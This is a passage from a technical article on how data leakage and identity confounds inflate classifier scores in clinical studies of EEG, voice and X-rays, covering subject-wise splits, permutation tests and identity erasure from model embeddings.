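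They then simulated a diagnosis, in which the value of feature n in record r from person s was

y = aβ_s + b·u_(s,n) + c·v_(s,r,n) + d·ε_n

Here β is +1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, u is a random value that stays the same in all of a person's records, v changes from record to record, and ε is the same for everybody. So b sets how much people differ from each other, and c sets how much one person's records vary.

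The extreme case where c is zero shows why the splits disagree. All of a person's records are then identical, so a classifier can make no errors in a record-wise test. Yet with the simulation's ten features, a = 0.5 and b = 2, even the best possible rule would misdiagnose about 21% of new people. Saeb and colleagues also tested their trained classifiers on ten newly simulated people. The subject-wise estimate was close to the true error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low, especially when the data included few people.

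In 2017, Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and found that 28 of 62 papers made the mistake of using a record-wise split. The median reported error was 5.6% in those papers and 13% in the papers with a subject-wise split. The papers covered different diseases and methods, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Both groups received about the same number of citations, which suggests that readers did not discount the record-wise results.

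The mistake remained common in research on EEG. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) used an unmodified published network to distinguish 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They cut each recording into two-second segments. Accuracy was 99.8% when they split the segments at random. It fell to 53.0% when they split by person, with a 95% confidence interval of 43.1% to 64.8%, so the network may have done no better than chance.

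Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 studies that applied deep learning to EEG. Only 17 clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split, while 39 split by segment, three did both, and four were unclear. These counts may somewhat overstate the problem, because the reviewers assumed a split by segment when a paper described segments but did not mention splitting by person. Some of the 39 also trained a separate model for each patient, and in that case it can be appropriate to split each person's data.

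The size of the gap depends on whether each person has one fixed label. Wang and colleagues showed this with EEG recordings of 50 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, listening to a series of ordinary and unusual sounds. They used the same recordings to train one network to identify the type of sound, which varied within each recording, and another to diagnose the disease, which was fixed for each person. The table compares their results with others, including those in *Impact of the Choice of Cross-Validation Techniques on the Results*, where Tougui, Jilbab and El Mhamdi (2021) tried to detect Parkinson's from voice recordings.

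| Task | People | One label per person? | Record-wise | Subject-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's from EEG (Brookshire and colleagues) | 98 | Yes | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| Seizures from EEG (Brookshire and colleagues) | 14 | No | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Parkinson's from EEG (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | Yes | 98.4% (F1) | 67.7% (F1) |
| Type of sound, same recordings (Wang and colleagues) | 50 | No | 65.3% (F1) | 64.4% (F1) |
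| Parkinson's from voice (Tougui and colleagues) | 2,463 | Yes | about 74% | about 63% |

The voice study had only two recordings per person, so even one extra recording from the same person can inflate a score. Including many people doesn't remove the problem either. In an earlier version of their study, Wang and colleagues used heart recordings from 17,596 people, and one network's F1 fell from 88% to 60% when they split the data by person.

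### The dispute over subject-wise splits

Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues before publication. The journal printed their comments with a reply, as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. They all agreed that classifiers can confuse identity with disease but disagreed about whether a subject-wise split is the right response.

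Little has questioned the argument that a record-wise split makes the training and test sets dependent. He wrote that records can cluster by person and still be independent draws from one mixture of people. In voice recordings from Parkinson's patients, he found an average correlation of only 0.06 between a person's successive recordings.

That correlation measures whether successive recordings drift together around the person's own average, not whether they share that average. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, two records from one person have a correlation of b²/(b² + c²) among people with the same diagnosis. This is 0.5 when b and c are equal, even without drift. Little's mixture also describes further records from people already in the study, but a diagnostic tool has to work for other people. Saeb and colleagues correctly replied that on a small dataset, a record-wise test would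 make it possible to "diagnose" Parkinson's from the length of people's noses.

Little's second objection was that subject-wise splits cause underfitting. If one person's records contain a pattern found in nobody else's, a classifier trained without that person can't learn it, so the low score might reflect missing data instead of a shortcut. Wang and colleagues later ran two tasks with the same people and the same split. If differences between people were the whole explanation, F1 should have fallen by similar amounts on both. It fell by 0.9 points on the sound task and 30.7 on the disease task, and the record-wise score for the disease stayed at 98% even when they shuffled the diagnoses among the people.

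Underfitting could still account for part of the larger drop. Thousands of sounds were available for training, but they came from only about 30 people, so the model had very few examples of who has Parkinson's. The same shortage will affect the model when it diagnoses new patients, so developers should not correct for it when predicting performance. However, each fold's model trains on fewer people than the final model will, so its score can be slightly too low.

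Little is also right that subject-wise scores are often very uncertain, because people differ and studies recruit few of them, and that a subject-wise split does not remove confounds that many people share. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can use age instead of signs of disease and still do well on new people from the same study. In the study by Brookshire and colleagues, the people with Alzheimer's were ten years older on average, so a score above chance would not have proved that the network had detected the disease.

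Little suggested running both splits and investigating any gap between their scores, which is easy to do. *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of survival in 24 minipigs, describes this as best practice because the record-wise score is too high and the subject-wise score too low. But the true score doesn't always lie between the two. Tougui and colleagues also tested their classifiers on a separate group of people, and for one type of classifier, the subject-wise cross-validation score was still about ten points too high, compared with about 20 for record-wise. Even when the true score does lie between them, a range as wide as the one in the Alzheimer's study, from 53.0% to 99.8%, wouldn't be useful.

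Saeb and colleagues conceded that, even with a subject-wise split, a developer who keeps trying new versions on the same people gradually fits the model to them. Developers can avoid this by setting aside a group of people at the start and testing on them only once, or by repeating the study on new people with a plan fixed in advance.

### Other things that records share

Training and test records can share more than people. In *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, Yin, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined programs that try to use brain scans to reconstruct the words a person is hearing. In the main dataset, 345 people listened to 27 stories, and many people heard the same story. A split by person therefore leaves the same stories on both sides, and the part of the program that writes the text can memorise them.

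With this split, a leading program scored 49.6 out of 100 on BLEU-1, which measures how many of its words match the real text. When Yin and colleagues fed it shuffled brain signals, it still scored 47.4. On a test set with new people and new stories, it scored 18.4. They then retrained the program with no person or story in both the training and test sets. It scored 22.8 with the real signals and 18.2 with shuffled ones, so fewer than five points depended on the brain signals. This stricter split requires discarding some records, such as those in which a person from the training set hears a story from the test set.

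With language models, data can also leak less obviously, through the labelled examples that developers often put in the prompt. The model doesn't train on these examples, but they influence its answers much as training data would. *Prompting is not enough* (Modenesi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such leaks, which the team found in August 2026 when they audited their own system. The system labelled passages from conversations between surgeons and the families of children with scoliosis, such as those where a surgeon explained the risks. The 21 recordings covered only 19 patients, because two patients had two recordings each.

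The system chose four labelled examples for each prompt and excluded any from the recording being tested. It did not exclude examples from the same patient's other recording, and these appeared in the prompt for three of the 21 recordings.

Excluding the whole patient fixed that leak but not the second one. To save time, the researchers had run the language model once on every patient, stored its answers, and used them to train a second model. In three of the 19 folds, the prompts that produced the training patients' answers had included labelled examples from the test patient. The test patient's labels could therefore reach the second model indirectly, even though no prompt about that patient contained them.

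Modenesi and colleagues did not estimate how much either leak changed the scores, but the change may have been small because so few recordings were affected. They left the affected results out of their main comparison. They advise generating everything that depends on labels, including prompt examples and stored answers, separately inside each fold.

### Match the split to the people the model will serve

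A subject-wise split is right for a model that will be used on new people. If the model will still be used on the people it was trained on, the test should include them. Varoquaux describes this as a choice between two averages. For new people, the developer wants the expected error over everyone the model might be used on, and for existing people, the expected error given who they are.

For existing users, the best choice is usually a time-based split, which trains on each person's earlier records and tests on the later ones. A record-wise split can give a similar result if the order of the records doesn't matter and they don't overlap. Otherwise, as Saeb and colleagues point out in their reply, it lets the classifier use later records to predict earlier ones.

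Overlap between samples can inflate a score more than having the same people in the training and test data. Wang and colleagues used scans of blood flow in the brain to tell whether 26 people were thinking of words or resting. They cut the scans into five-second samples, each overlapping the next by 80%. One network had an F1 of 83.7% with a random split, 59.0% with a time-based split of the same people's data, and 55.0% with a subject-wise split. Most of the apparent skill came from near-copies of the test samples in the training data. A developer who compared only the random and subject-wise splits would have attributed the drop to differences between people.

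The expense office judges mostly the same staff from year to year, so it could train on claims up to a set date and test on later ones. If the employee with the blue forms went on cheating, the blue-form rule would pass this test, and it would work in practice until somebody else got a blue form. An office that hires new staff also needs a subject-wise score, and should report the two scores separately.

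### The number of people sets the uncertainty

A thousand records from ten people are much weaker evidence about new people than a thousand records from a thousand people. If n people supply m records each, and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's successes on two records from the same person, the test set is worth about

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent records. However many records each person adds, this number can never exceed n/ρ.

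In the Alzheimer's study, 98 people supplied roughly 150 segments each, or about 14,700 in all. If the segments were independent, an accuracy of 53% would have a margin of error of less than one point. If the network is either right about all of a person's segments or wrong about all of them, ρ is 1, the test set has only as much information as 98 independent records, and the margin is about ten points. Brookshire and colleagues report an interval about that wide.

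A simple way to get a reliable interval is to resample people instead of records. The developer randomly draws as many people as the dataset contains, with replacement, and recalculates the score from all of their records. The developer repeats this at least a thousand times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Modenesi and colleagues did this with their 19 patients.

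The blue-form rule had a record-wise recall of 75%. Resampling claims gives an interval of roughly 65% to 85%, but resampling employees widens it to between 0% and more than 90%, because about 37% of those samples leave out the one employee who used blue forms.

Rare classes need particular care. In Modenesi and colleagues' data, 126 passages were labelled for a patient's confidence in managing their own care, but these came from only ten stretches of conversation with six patients. None of the models detected this confidence reliably, and the researchers concluded that they had too few independent examples to judge.

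Varoquaux advises against holding out one case at a time and recommends many random splits, each with 10% to 20% of the data in the test set. For a subject-wise split, this means 10% to 20% of the people. Repeating the split makes the result depend less on which people happen to be in one test set, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the data.

### Testing at a new site

Splitting the data by person still leaves each hospital on both sides, so it cannot expose a classifier that recognises hospitals, such as the pneumonia detector Geirhos and colleagues describe. The best-known evidence comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which covers 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2%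 of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

One network was trained on combined data from Mount Sinai and NIH, with each patient on only one side of the split. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. When the two original hospitals were evaluated separately, its AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733.

The combined score was higher than either of its parts because the AUC also counts pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. In most of those pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai, so a model can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital from the X-ray alone, correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

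To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the score at those two hospitals rose, but the score in Indiana did not.

The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 0.815 is imprecise, with an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on a single hospital's data did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital. Merged datasets still have the same weakness eight years after the study. In 2026, Vangala and colleagues found that file properties alone separated brain scans with tumours from scans without.

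A developer with data from several sites can hold out one whole site at a time, and should also report the score within each site. With only three or four sites, the result is a rough warning rather than a precise estimate, because so few sites can't represent all the others.

### Report results for each person

An average over records gives the most weight to the people who supplied the most records. In the record-wise test, the blue-form rule caught 75% of the frauds but only one of the 21 employees who had committed them, so its recall by person was about 5%. Calculating recall by person requires no new split or retraining, and it would have revealed the problem immediately.

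When each person has a single label, as in most diagnoses, the developer can combine the predictions for each person's records into one, for example by majority vote, and count how many people the classifier gets right. When labels vary within a person, the developer can calculate each person's accuracy and recall and report the median and the lowest tenth. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, includes an Amazon product review task that tests models on reviewers absent from the training data and ranks them mainly by accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

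Some of the spread in accuracy between people is due to chance. If a classifier is 80% accurate for everybody and each person has ten records, about 12% of people will still score 60% or less. A developer should compare the observed spread with the spread expected from chance before concluding that the classifier fails certain people.

More recently, Del Pup and colleagues trained many models for each test person, changing only which other person's data they used to decide when to stop training. For some people in the disease tasks, accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Chance can't explain this spread, because a classifier that guessed between two diagnoses would get about half of a person's segments right. An accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gives the wrong diagnosis. Del Pup and colleagues suggest that the networks label new people by their resemblance to individuals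 in the training data. A healthy person whose EEG resembles one patient's would then receive that patient's diagnosis in almost every segment.

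## Measure how much of the score comes from recognising people

When the record-wise score is much higher than the subject-wise one, the classifier may be recognising people, or it may have had too few people to learn the condition. A permutation test helps to tell these apart by replacing the real labels with one random label per person, used for all of that person's records. The classifier can then no longer learn the condition, but it can still recognise people and recall their labels.

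### The permutation test

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, describe the test for data in which each person has one label throughout, such as a diagnosis:

1. Divide the data with a record-wise split.
2. Train the classifier on the real labels and note its test score.
3. Shuffle the labels between people, keeping each person's records together. A patient with 100 recordings may become a healthy person with 100 recordings.
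4. Train a new classifier on the shuffled training labels, and score it against the shuffled test labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000.

Comparing the shuffled scores with chance shows whether the classifier recognises people. If their AUCs centre on 0.9 instead of 0.5, it can identify people well enough to recall arbitrary labels. Comparing the real score with the shuffled ones shows whether the classifier has also learned something about the condition. If b of B shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

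p = (1 + b)/(1 + B)

A small value means that recognising people is unlikely to explain the whole score. The 1s count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so with 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible value is 1/1,001. Chaibub Neto and colleagues leave out the 1s and so report some p-values of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that a p-value of zero is an error whenever the shuffles are a random sample.

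Retraining in step 4 takes most of the computing time, but the test doesn't work without it. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes a software package for finding leaks, used a quicker version that trains one classifier and shuffles the labels against its fixed predictions. That version can show that the predictions are related to the labels, but not whether the relation comes from real signal or a leak.

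A formal test of whether the classifier recognises people takes far more computing. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also shuffled the recordings, so that each person's recordings were no longer grouped together, and repeated the whole label test on each shuffled dataset. With 1,000 of these datasets and 300 label shuffles for each, they had to train 300,000 classifiers. In practice, the shuffled scores are often far enough from chance that the formal test is unnecessary.

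### Eight people and 70 labellings

Suppose a study has eight people, four of them ill, and each person supplies one record for training and one for testing. There are 70 ways to choose which four people to label "ill". The table compares two extreme classifiers. The first recognises all eight people. The second can't tell individuals apart and uses only one measurement, which is high in all the ill people and low in all the healthy ones.

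| Ill people who keep the label "ill" | Labellings | AUC from recognising people | AUC from the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the real labels) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0 (the labels reversed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first classifier has a perfect score on all 70 labellings, so its p-value is 70/70, or 1. The second has a perfect score on only the real labels and their exact reverse, because it learns whichever label goes with a high measurement. Its p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. A classifier could reach the minimum of 1/70, or 0.014, only if it did worse on the reversed labels than on the real ones. With six people, three of them ill, there are only 20 labellings. The p-value of a classifier that treats the two labels alike then can't go below 2/20, or 0.1, so it can't reach the usual 5% level, however many records each person supplies.

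The second classifier's average AUC over the 70 labellings is 0.63, although it can't recognise anybody. Most random labellings are still partly related to the disease, and the classifier uses that relation. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated 20 people who differed only in whether they were ill. The median AUC with shuffled labels was 0.55. An average or median slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises individuals.

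Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, avoid this by using only labellings in which exactly half of each group keeps its label. These are the 36 labellings in the table's middle row, or 18 if a labelling and its reverse count as one, and the measurement scores 0.5 on all of them. They recommend at least six people per group, which gives 200 labellings counted the second way and allows p-values of about 0.01. However, a permutation p-value is usually justified by the real labelling being one of several equally likely ones, and the real labelling isn't in this restricted set.

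### Parkinson's disease from voices and finger taps

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease used their phones to record their voices and do a tapping exercise. The smallest group had 11 men with the disease and 11 men of the same ages without it, each with at least 100 recordings.

With a record-wise split, the voice classifier had an AUC of 0.952 on the real diagnoses and a median AUC of 0.954 on shuffled ones. The real score was in the middle of the shuffled scores (p = 0.58), and the p-value was above 0.05 in all 30 random splits. The classifier had apparently learned to tell the 22 men apart but learned very little about Parkinson's. A shortage of people can lower a subject-wise score, as Little argued, but it can't explain why the classifier predicted shuffled diagnoses this well.

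For tapping, the shuffled scores were also far above chance, but the real score was higher than nearly all of them (p = 0.014), so this classifier had also learned something about the disease. The evidence for a disease signal was slightly weaker with a subject-wise split (p = 0.055). Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest that people are easier to identify from voice recordings because these also pick up background noise and the distance between mouth and microphone.

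The researchers repeated the analysis with more people, up to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, and the shuffled scores fell. They attribute this to the difficulty of telling more people apart. But the minimum number of recordings per person also fell, from 100 to 10, which gave the classifier fewer examples of each person, so the two causes can't be separated. In the largest voice group, the real scores moved towards the top of the shuffled range, but no split had a p-value below 0.05.

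### Autism and the problem of a perfect score

Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, recorded 1,600 hand movements as 40 children, half of them autistic, reached for a bottle. With a record-wise split, a classifier correctly labelled every child as autistic or not, even when it trained on only four children. The same kind of classifier could also identify each of the 40 children from their movements.

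In the permutation test, the classifier scored above 50% with every shuffled labelling and did not do significantly better with the real labels (p = 0.170). Cavallo and colleagues concluded that the record-wise classifier had not learned the difference between the groups. But with a subject-wise split, accuracy was 75%, significantly above chance (p = 0.01), so the movements did contain information about autism.

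The record-wise test was poorly suited to detecting a real signal. No classifier can score above 100%, and about one in six shuffled labellings reached that score, so even a classifier that had learned a great deal about autism would have had the same p-value. When the shuffled scores are close to the maximum, a high p-value doesn't show whether there is a real signal, and the developer has to look for one with a subject-wise split.

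Grouping the inner folds by person also mattered in this study. When the researchers chose the classifier's settings with subject-wise folds, its accuracy on new children was 75%. When they used record-wise folds instead, accuracy was 58%, which was not significantly above chance.

### An identity-only control

The identity-only baseline for the expense archive is given each employee's name. A stricter control must identify each person from the same features the classifier uses. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) built such a control for EEG recordings from 63 people, 33 of whom had major depression. They trained a model only to recognise each person from two-second segments, then replaced each person in its predictions with that person's diagnosis. The resulting AUC for depression was 1.000, although the model was trained without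 diagnoses.

| Model | Split | AUC for depression |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to recognise people, scored by person | Record-wise | 1.000 |
| Trained on diagnoses, scored by segment | Record-wise | 0.9996 |
| Trained on diagnoses, scored by segment | Subject-wise | 0.939 |

The control would have scored just as well if the depression labels had been assigned to people at random, because a model that recognises everybody can recall any label. It shows that recognising people is enough to get the near-perfect record-wise score, but not that the classifier trained on diagnoses relied on doing so. Its advantage is that it requires one extra model instead of 1,000.

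A leak can inflate a score even when the features carry a real signal. The record-wise score was too high, but the same features also separated depressed from healthy people the classifier had never seen, with a subject-wise AUC of 0.939. Part of that AUC may come from other differences between the groups. Ugail and colleagues kept every segment, including noisy ones, and acknowledge that the features may reflect recording conditions as well as brain activity.

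### How strongly a feature marks a person

The intraclass correlation measures how much of a feature's variation comes from stable differences between people, before anyone trains a classifier. Ugail and colleagues describe each measurement of a feature as

x_ijk = μ + α_i + γ_j + ε_ijk

where μ is the overall average, α_i is the amount by which person i differs from it, γ_j is the effect of recording session j, and ε_ijk is whatever remains in segment k. If σ_α², σ_γ² and σ_ε² are the variances of the last three terms, the intraclass correlation is

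ICC(2,1) = σ_α² / (σ_α² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²)

The value is 1 if a feature differs between people but never changes within a person, and 0 if people don't differ consistently. For 15 people recorded four times over 199 days, the average over 630 EEG features was 0.702 (95% confidence interval 0.609 to 0.737). Differences between sessions accounted for 2.4% of the variance. In a second dataset of 103 people, the average was 0.807. The researchers calculated these values from session averages, which smooth out much of the noise, so the values for single two-second segments are probably lower.

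The people remained identifiable even after long gaps between recordings. A model trained on the first day identified the 15 people on day 200 with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 99% on the first day and about 7% by chance. Recognising people can therefore still raise a model's score when a study trains on old recordings and tests on new ones from the same people.

Jamalabadi and colleagues worked out how much such differences inflate a score. If K people in each class supply many records, and the classes don't differ at all, the expected record-wise accuracy of a simple linear classifier is

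1 − (1/π) arctan √(2(K/ICC − 1))

With an ICC of 0.7, this is 65% for two people per class, 56% for ten and 52% for 100. The formula treats the data as points along a single line, and the inflation grows when a classifier can combine many features. In one of their own EEG experiments, ten people looked at pictures of faces and ten others looked at houses. A classifier identified the kind of picture with 82.4% accuracy, but the average with shuffled labels was 78.5%. The difference was only just significant (p < 0.045).

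A high ICC is a warning, but a low average ICC doesn't show that a dataset is safe, because a few highly personal features may be enough to identify someone, and so may many weak ones combined.

### When one person has several labels

The basic test doesn't work for the expense archive, because many employees filed both honest and fraudulent claims. An employee's labels can't be moved as a block to another employee either, because one may have filed 60 claims and the other ten. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggested restricted permutations, which shuffle labels only within groups, as a possible extension, but left the details to later work. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, for example, shuffled the values to be predicted only among people scanned at the same site. This preserves any relation between site and outcome but breaks the link between the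 outcome and the brain images.

To apply the idea to identity, a developer can shuffle the labels within each person. Each person keeps the same share of each label, but the labels are assigned at random among their records. In the expense archive, all 60 claims on blue forms stay fraudulent, because the employee who filed them has no honest claims to exchange labels with. The blue-form rule therefore has an AUC of 0.875 after every shuffle, the same as with the real labels, and its p-value is 1. A classifier that checked receipts would do worse after shuffling, because the fraud labels of the 20 occasional cheats would move to their other claims.

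*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) used this kind of shuffle on seizure recordings. The real AUC was 0.793, and the average after shuffling within each person was 0.502 (p = 0.0099). None of the people in the test set were in the training data, so recognising them couldn't have helped in either case. The result shows that the model had learned something about which moments in a recording were seizures.

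Shuffling every label in the dataset freely is less informative. When Wang and colleagues did this in their experiment with ordinary and unusual sounds, the record-wise F1 fell from 65% to 50%. They took this as evidence that identity can't serve as a shortcut when labels vary within a person. But a free shuffle also removes any differences in how often each person has each label, which a classifier could exploit by recognising people. The test would miss a classifier that relied on recognising the employee with the blue forms, because the shuffle would leave most of that employee's 60 claims labelled honest.

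Restricted permutations reveal little when most labels can't move. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) reports a study of walking and Parkinson's disease in 133 people. One site had only patients and another had only healthy people, so shuffling within sites left 98 of the 133 labels unchanged. The average score with these shuffles was 0.867, compared with 0.498 when labels could move between sites. The researchers rightly did not calculate a p-value, but the high average is a clear sign that the diagnosis can be largely predicted from the site alone.

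The same method works for any attribute that records share. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) used eye movements to predict whether people had correctly answered a question about a program. Shuffling the labels within each program still gave an average AUC of 0.71 for one measure, because the eye movements revealed which program a person was looking at.

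### Why the shuffled score is not an exact share

When the condition has a real effect, a shuffled AUC of 0.8 from a restricted permutation does not measure how much of the score comes from identity. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues showed this in a later paper, *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019), and withdrew their earlier advice to use restricted permutations in this way.

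Their argument uses a linear model with three quantities, each with a variance of 1: a disease Y, a confounder A such as age, and a feature X such as walking speed. Let r be the correlation between age and disease, a the direct effect of age on walking, and d the direct effect of the disease. The part of the relation between disease and walking that comes from age is ar. After shuffling the diagnoses among people of the same age, the average covariance between diagnosis and walking is

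ar + dr²

The second term comes from the disease. In an invented example, age has no direct effect on walking (a = 0), the disease has an effect of 0.5, and the correlation between age and disease is 0.6. The shuffled covariance is then 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18, out of a total of 0.5. A developer would wrongly attribute more than a third of the total to age.

This resembles the eight-person example, where a classifier that recognised nobody averaged 0.63. The shuffled average tends to overstate the role of identity when the real signal is strong. The p-value is more dependable because it tests only whether the real labels do better than labels that preserve the suspected shortcut. To find out whether a correction for a confounder has worked, Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead test how the confounder, the diagnosis and the classifier's predictions are related, and compare the result with the pattern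 each correction should produce. If matching people by age has worked, age is no longer related to the diagnosis, although the predictions can still vary with age. If removing age from the features has worked, the predictions no longer vary with age among people who have the same diagnosis. In the mPower data, matching produced the expected pattern, but correcting the features did not.

### Testing what remains after a subject-wise split

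A subject-wise split prevents recognition from raising the score, but a good score can still be due to luck, especially if the developer tried several models and reported the best. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, tests for this with the same shuffle of labels between people. On each shuffled dataset, the developer repeats the entire analysis, including making the folds, adjusting the settings and choosing between models.

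In simulations with 40 people and no real effect, selecting the best of eight models and then running the permutation test on that model alone produced a false positive in 24% of runs. Repeating the selection for every shuffle reduced this to 4%, close to the intended 5%. Each figure comes from only 25 to 30 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. A test that treated every record as independent produced false positives in 70% to 80% of runs.

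Alve then tested two real depression datasets. Wrist movements from 55 people gave an AUC of 0.928 (p = 0.005), while phone data from 38 students, only seven of whom were depressed, gave 0.636 (p = 0.17). Five of the 23 patients in the first dataset were in hospital, where ward routine could have shaped their movements. Without them the AUC was 0.927, so ward routine did not explain the result, though other confounds still might.

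## Look for identity inside the model

A classifier that does well on new people may still rely on personal traits, because a subject-wise split does not remove differences, such as age, between the patients and the healthy people in a study. A permutation test guards against coincidence, but not against a difference caused by how the researchers recruited the two groups.

Researchers can look for such traits in a model's embeddings. A pretrained model converts each input into an embedding, a list of often a few hundred numbers, before a final layer computes the answer. Lin and colleagues, who rechecked the chronic stress recordings, searched the embeddings of three EEG foundation models for signs of each person's identity. They use the term "identity trap" to mean that good accuracy on new people can come from either a real sign of the condition or stable traits that correlate with the label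 in one particular group.

### Four datasets and three models

Lin and colleagues chose their datasets based on whether each person has recordings under both labels and whether earlier research has established a brain signal that separates the labels across people. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for the three models when no person appears in both the training and test sets.

| Dataset | People | Both labels for each person? | Established signal? | Accuracy on new people |
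|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | Yes | Yes | 69% to 76% |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | Yes | No | 48% to 56% |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | No | Yes | 75% to 81% |
| Chronic stress | 17 | For 3 of 17 | No | 43% to 50% |

The ranges include scores from both a simple classifier on the unchanged embeddings and a fully fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning scored higher in only three of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

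The earlier score of 0.90 on the stress data came from the best of four random splits that put the same people in the training and test sets. The worst split scored 0.67. When no person appeared in both sets, the models did no better than guessing, so there is no success to explain. The Alzheimer's data are harder to interpret, because the models do well on new people but each person has only one diagnosis.

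### How much of an embedding is identity

The first of the five tests, variance decomposition, measures how much of the variation between embeddings comes from differences between people. If x_i is the embedding of one five-second window, m is the average of all windows, and m_s is the average of the n_s windows from person s, then identity's share is

Σ_s n_s‖m_s − m‖² / Σ_i‖x_i − m‖²

The label's share comes from the same formula, with the windows grouped by label. Identity's share resembles an intraclass correlation for the whole embedding.

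| Dataset | Identity, before and after fine-tuning | Label, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 27–30%, 45–60% | 1–2%, 3–10% |
| Sleep deprivation | 31–39%, 49–51% | 0.5–2%, 0.3% |
| Alzheimer's | 46–59%, 79–82% | 5–7%, 5–13% |
| Stress | 18–21%, 53–81% | 1–3%, 2–3% |

Identity would have the larger share even in random data, because there are more people than labels. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the shares with those in random data of the same size. Before fine-tuning, identity's share was 13 to 89 times as large as in the random data. These multiples are a poor guide to how strongly a model represents identity. With S people and N windows, the random share is about (S − 1)/(N − 1), so cutting the recordings into more windows raises the multiple. Identity's share is smallest on the stress data, at about a fifth, but the multiple there is 63 to 71,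 compared with only 13 to 15 on the arithmetic data, where the share is larger.

Fine-tuning raised identity's share in all 12 combinations, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points in the six combinations with an established signal and changed by −1.9 to +0.8 points in the other six. Lin and colleagues report p = 0.0022 for this difference, but the 12 combinations come from only four datasets, two in each group. Chance alone would rank both datasets with an established signal above the other two one time in six.

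### Erasing identity

The second test removes identity from the embeddings and checks whether the label becomes easier or harder to predict. Lin and colleagues used *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a method that guarantees no linear classifier, such as logistic regression, can detect the erased property.

The guarantee rests on a theorem that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding. One half of the proof is short. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so its average over a class equals the score of that class's average embedding. If all the classes have the same average embedding, they also have the same average score. For the usual (convex) losses, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score, so giving every input that score would do at least as well.

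LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

1. Rescale the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening).
2. Remove the directions in which the class averages differ. For k people there are at most k − 1 of these.
3. Undo the rescaling.

The formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ), where μ is the average embedding, W does the rescaling, W⁺ undoes it, and P picks out the directions to remove. Among all linear transformations that achieve the guarantee (including those that add a constant), this one makes the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it holds exactly only on the data used to calculate the averages.

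Before erasure, a linear probe (a small classifier trained on the embeddings) identified the right person for 59% to 99.5% of windows. Afterwards, it did no better than chance on any dataset. A nonlinear probe could still identify people from the embeddings of one model, REVE, with 56% accuracy on the sleep data (chance is about 3%) and 40% on the stress data (chance is about 7%).

On the arithmetic data, erasing identity raised the accuracy of label prediction by 6.0, 7.4 and 12.0 points for the three models. Before erasure, all three did worse than a simple classifier using hand-designed features, which scored 84.7%. After erasure, the best of them reached 87.5%. On the sleep data, accuracy started near chance and rose by 0.9 to 7.4 points. In further experiments, accuracy rose by 4 to 27 points in all nine combinations with an established signal and fell in five of the six without one.

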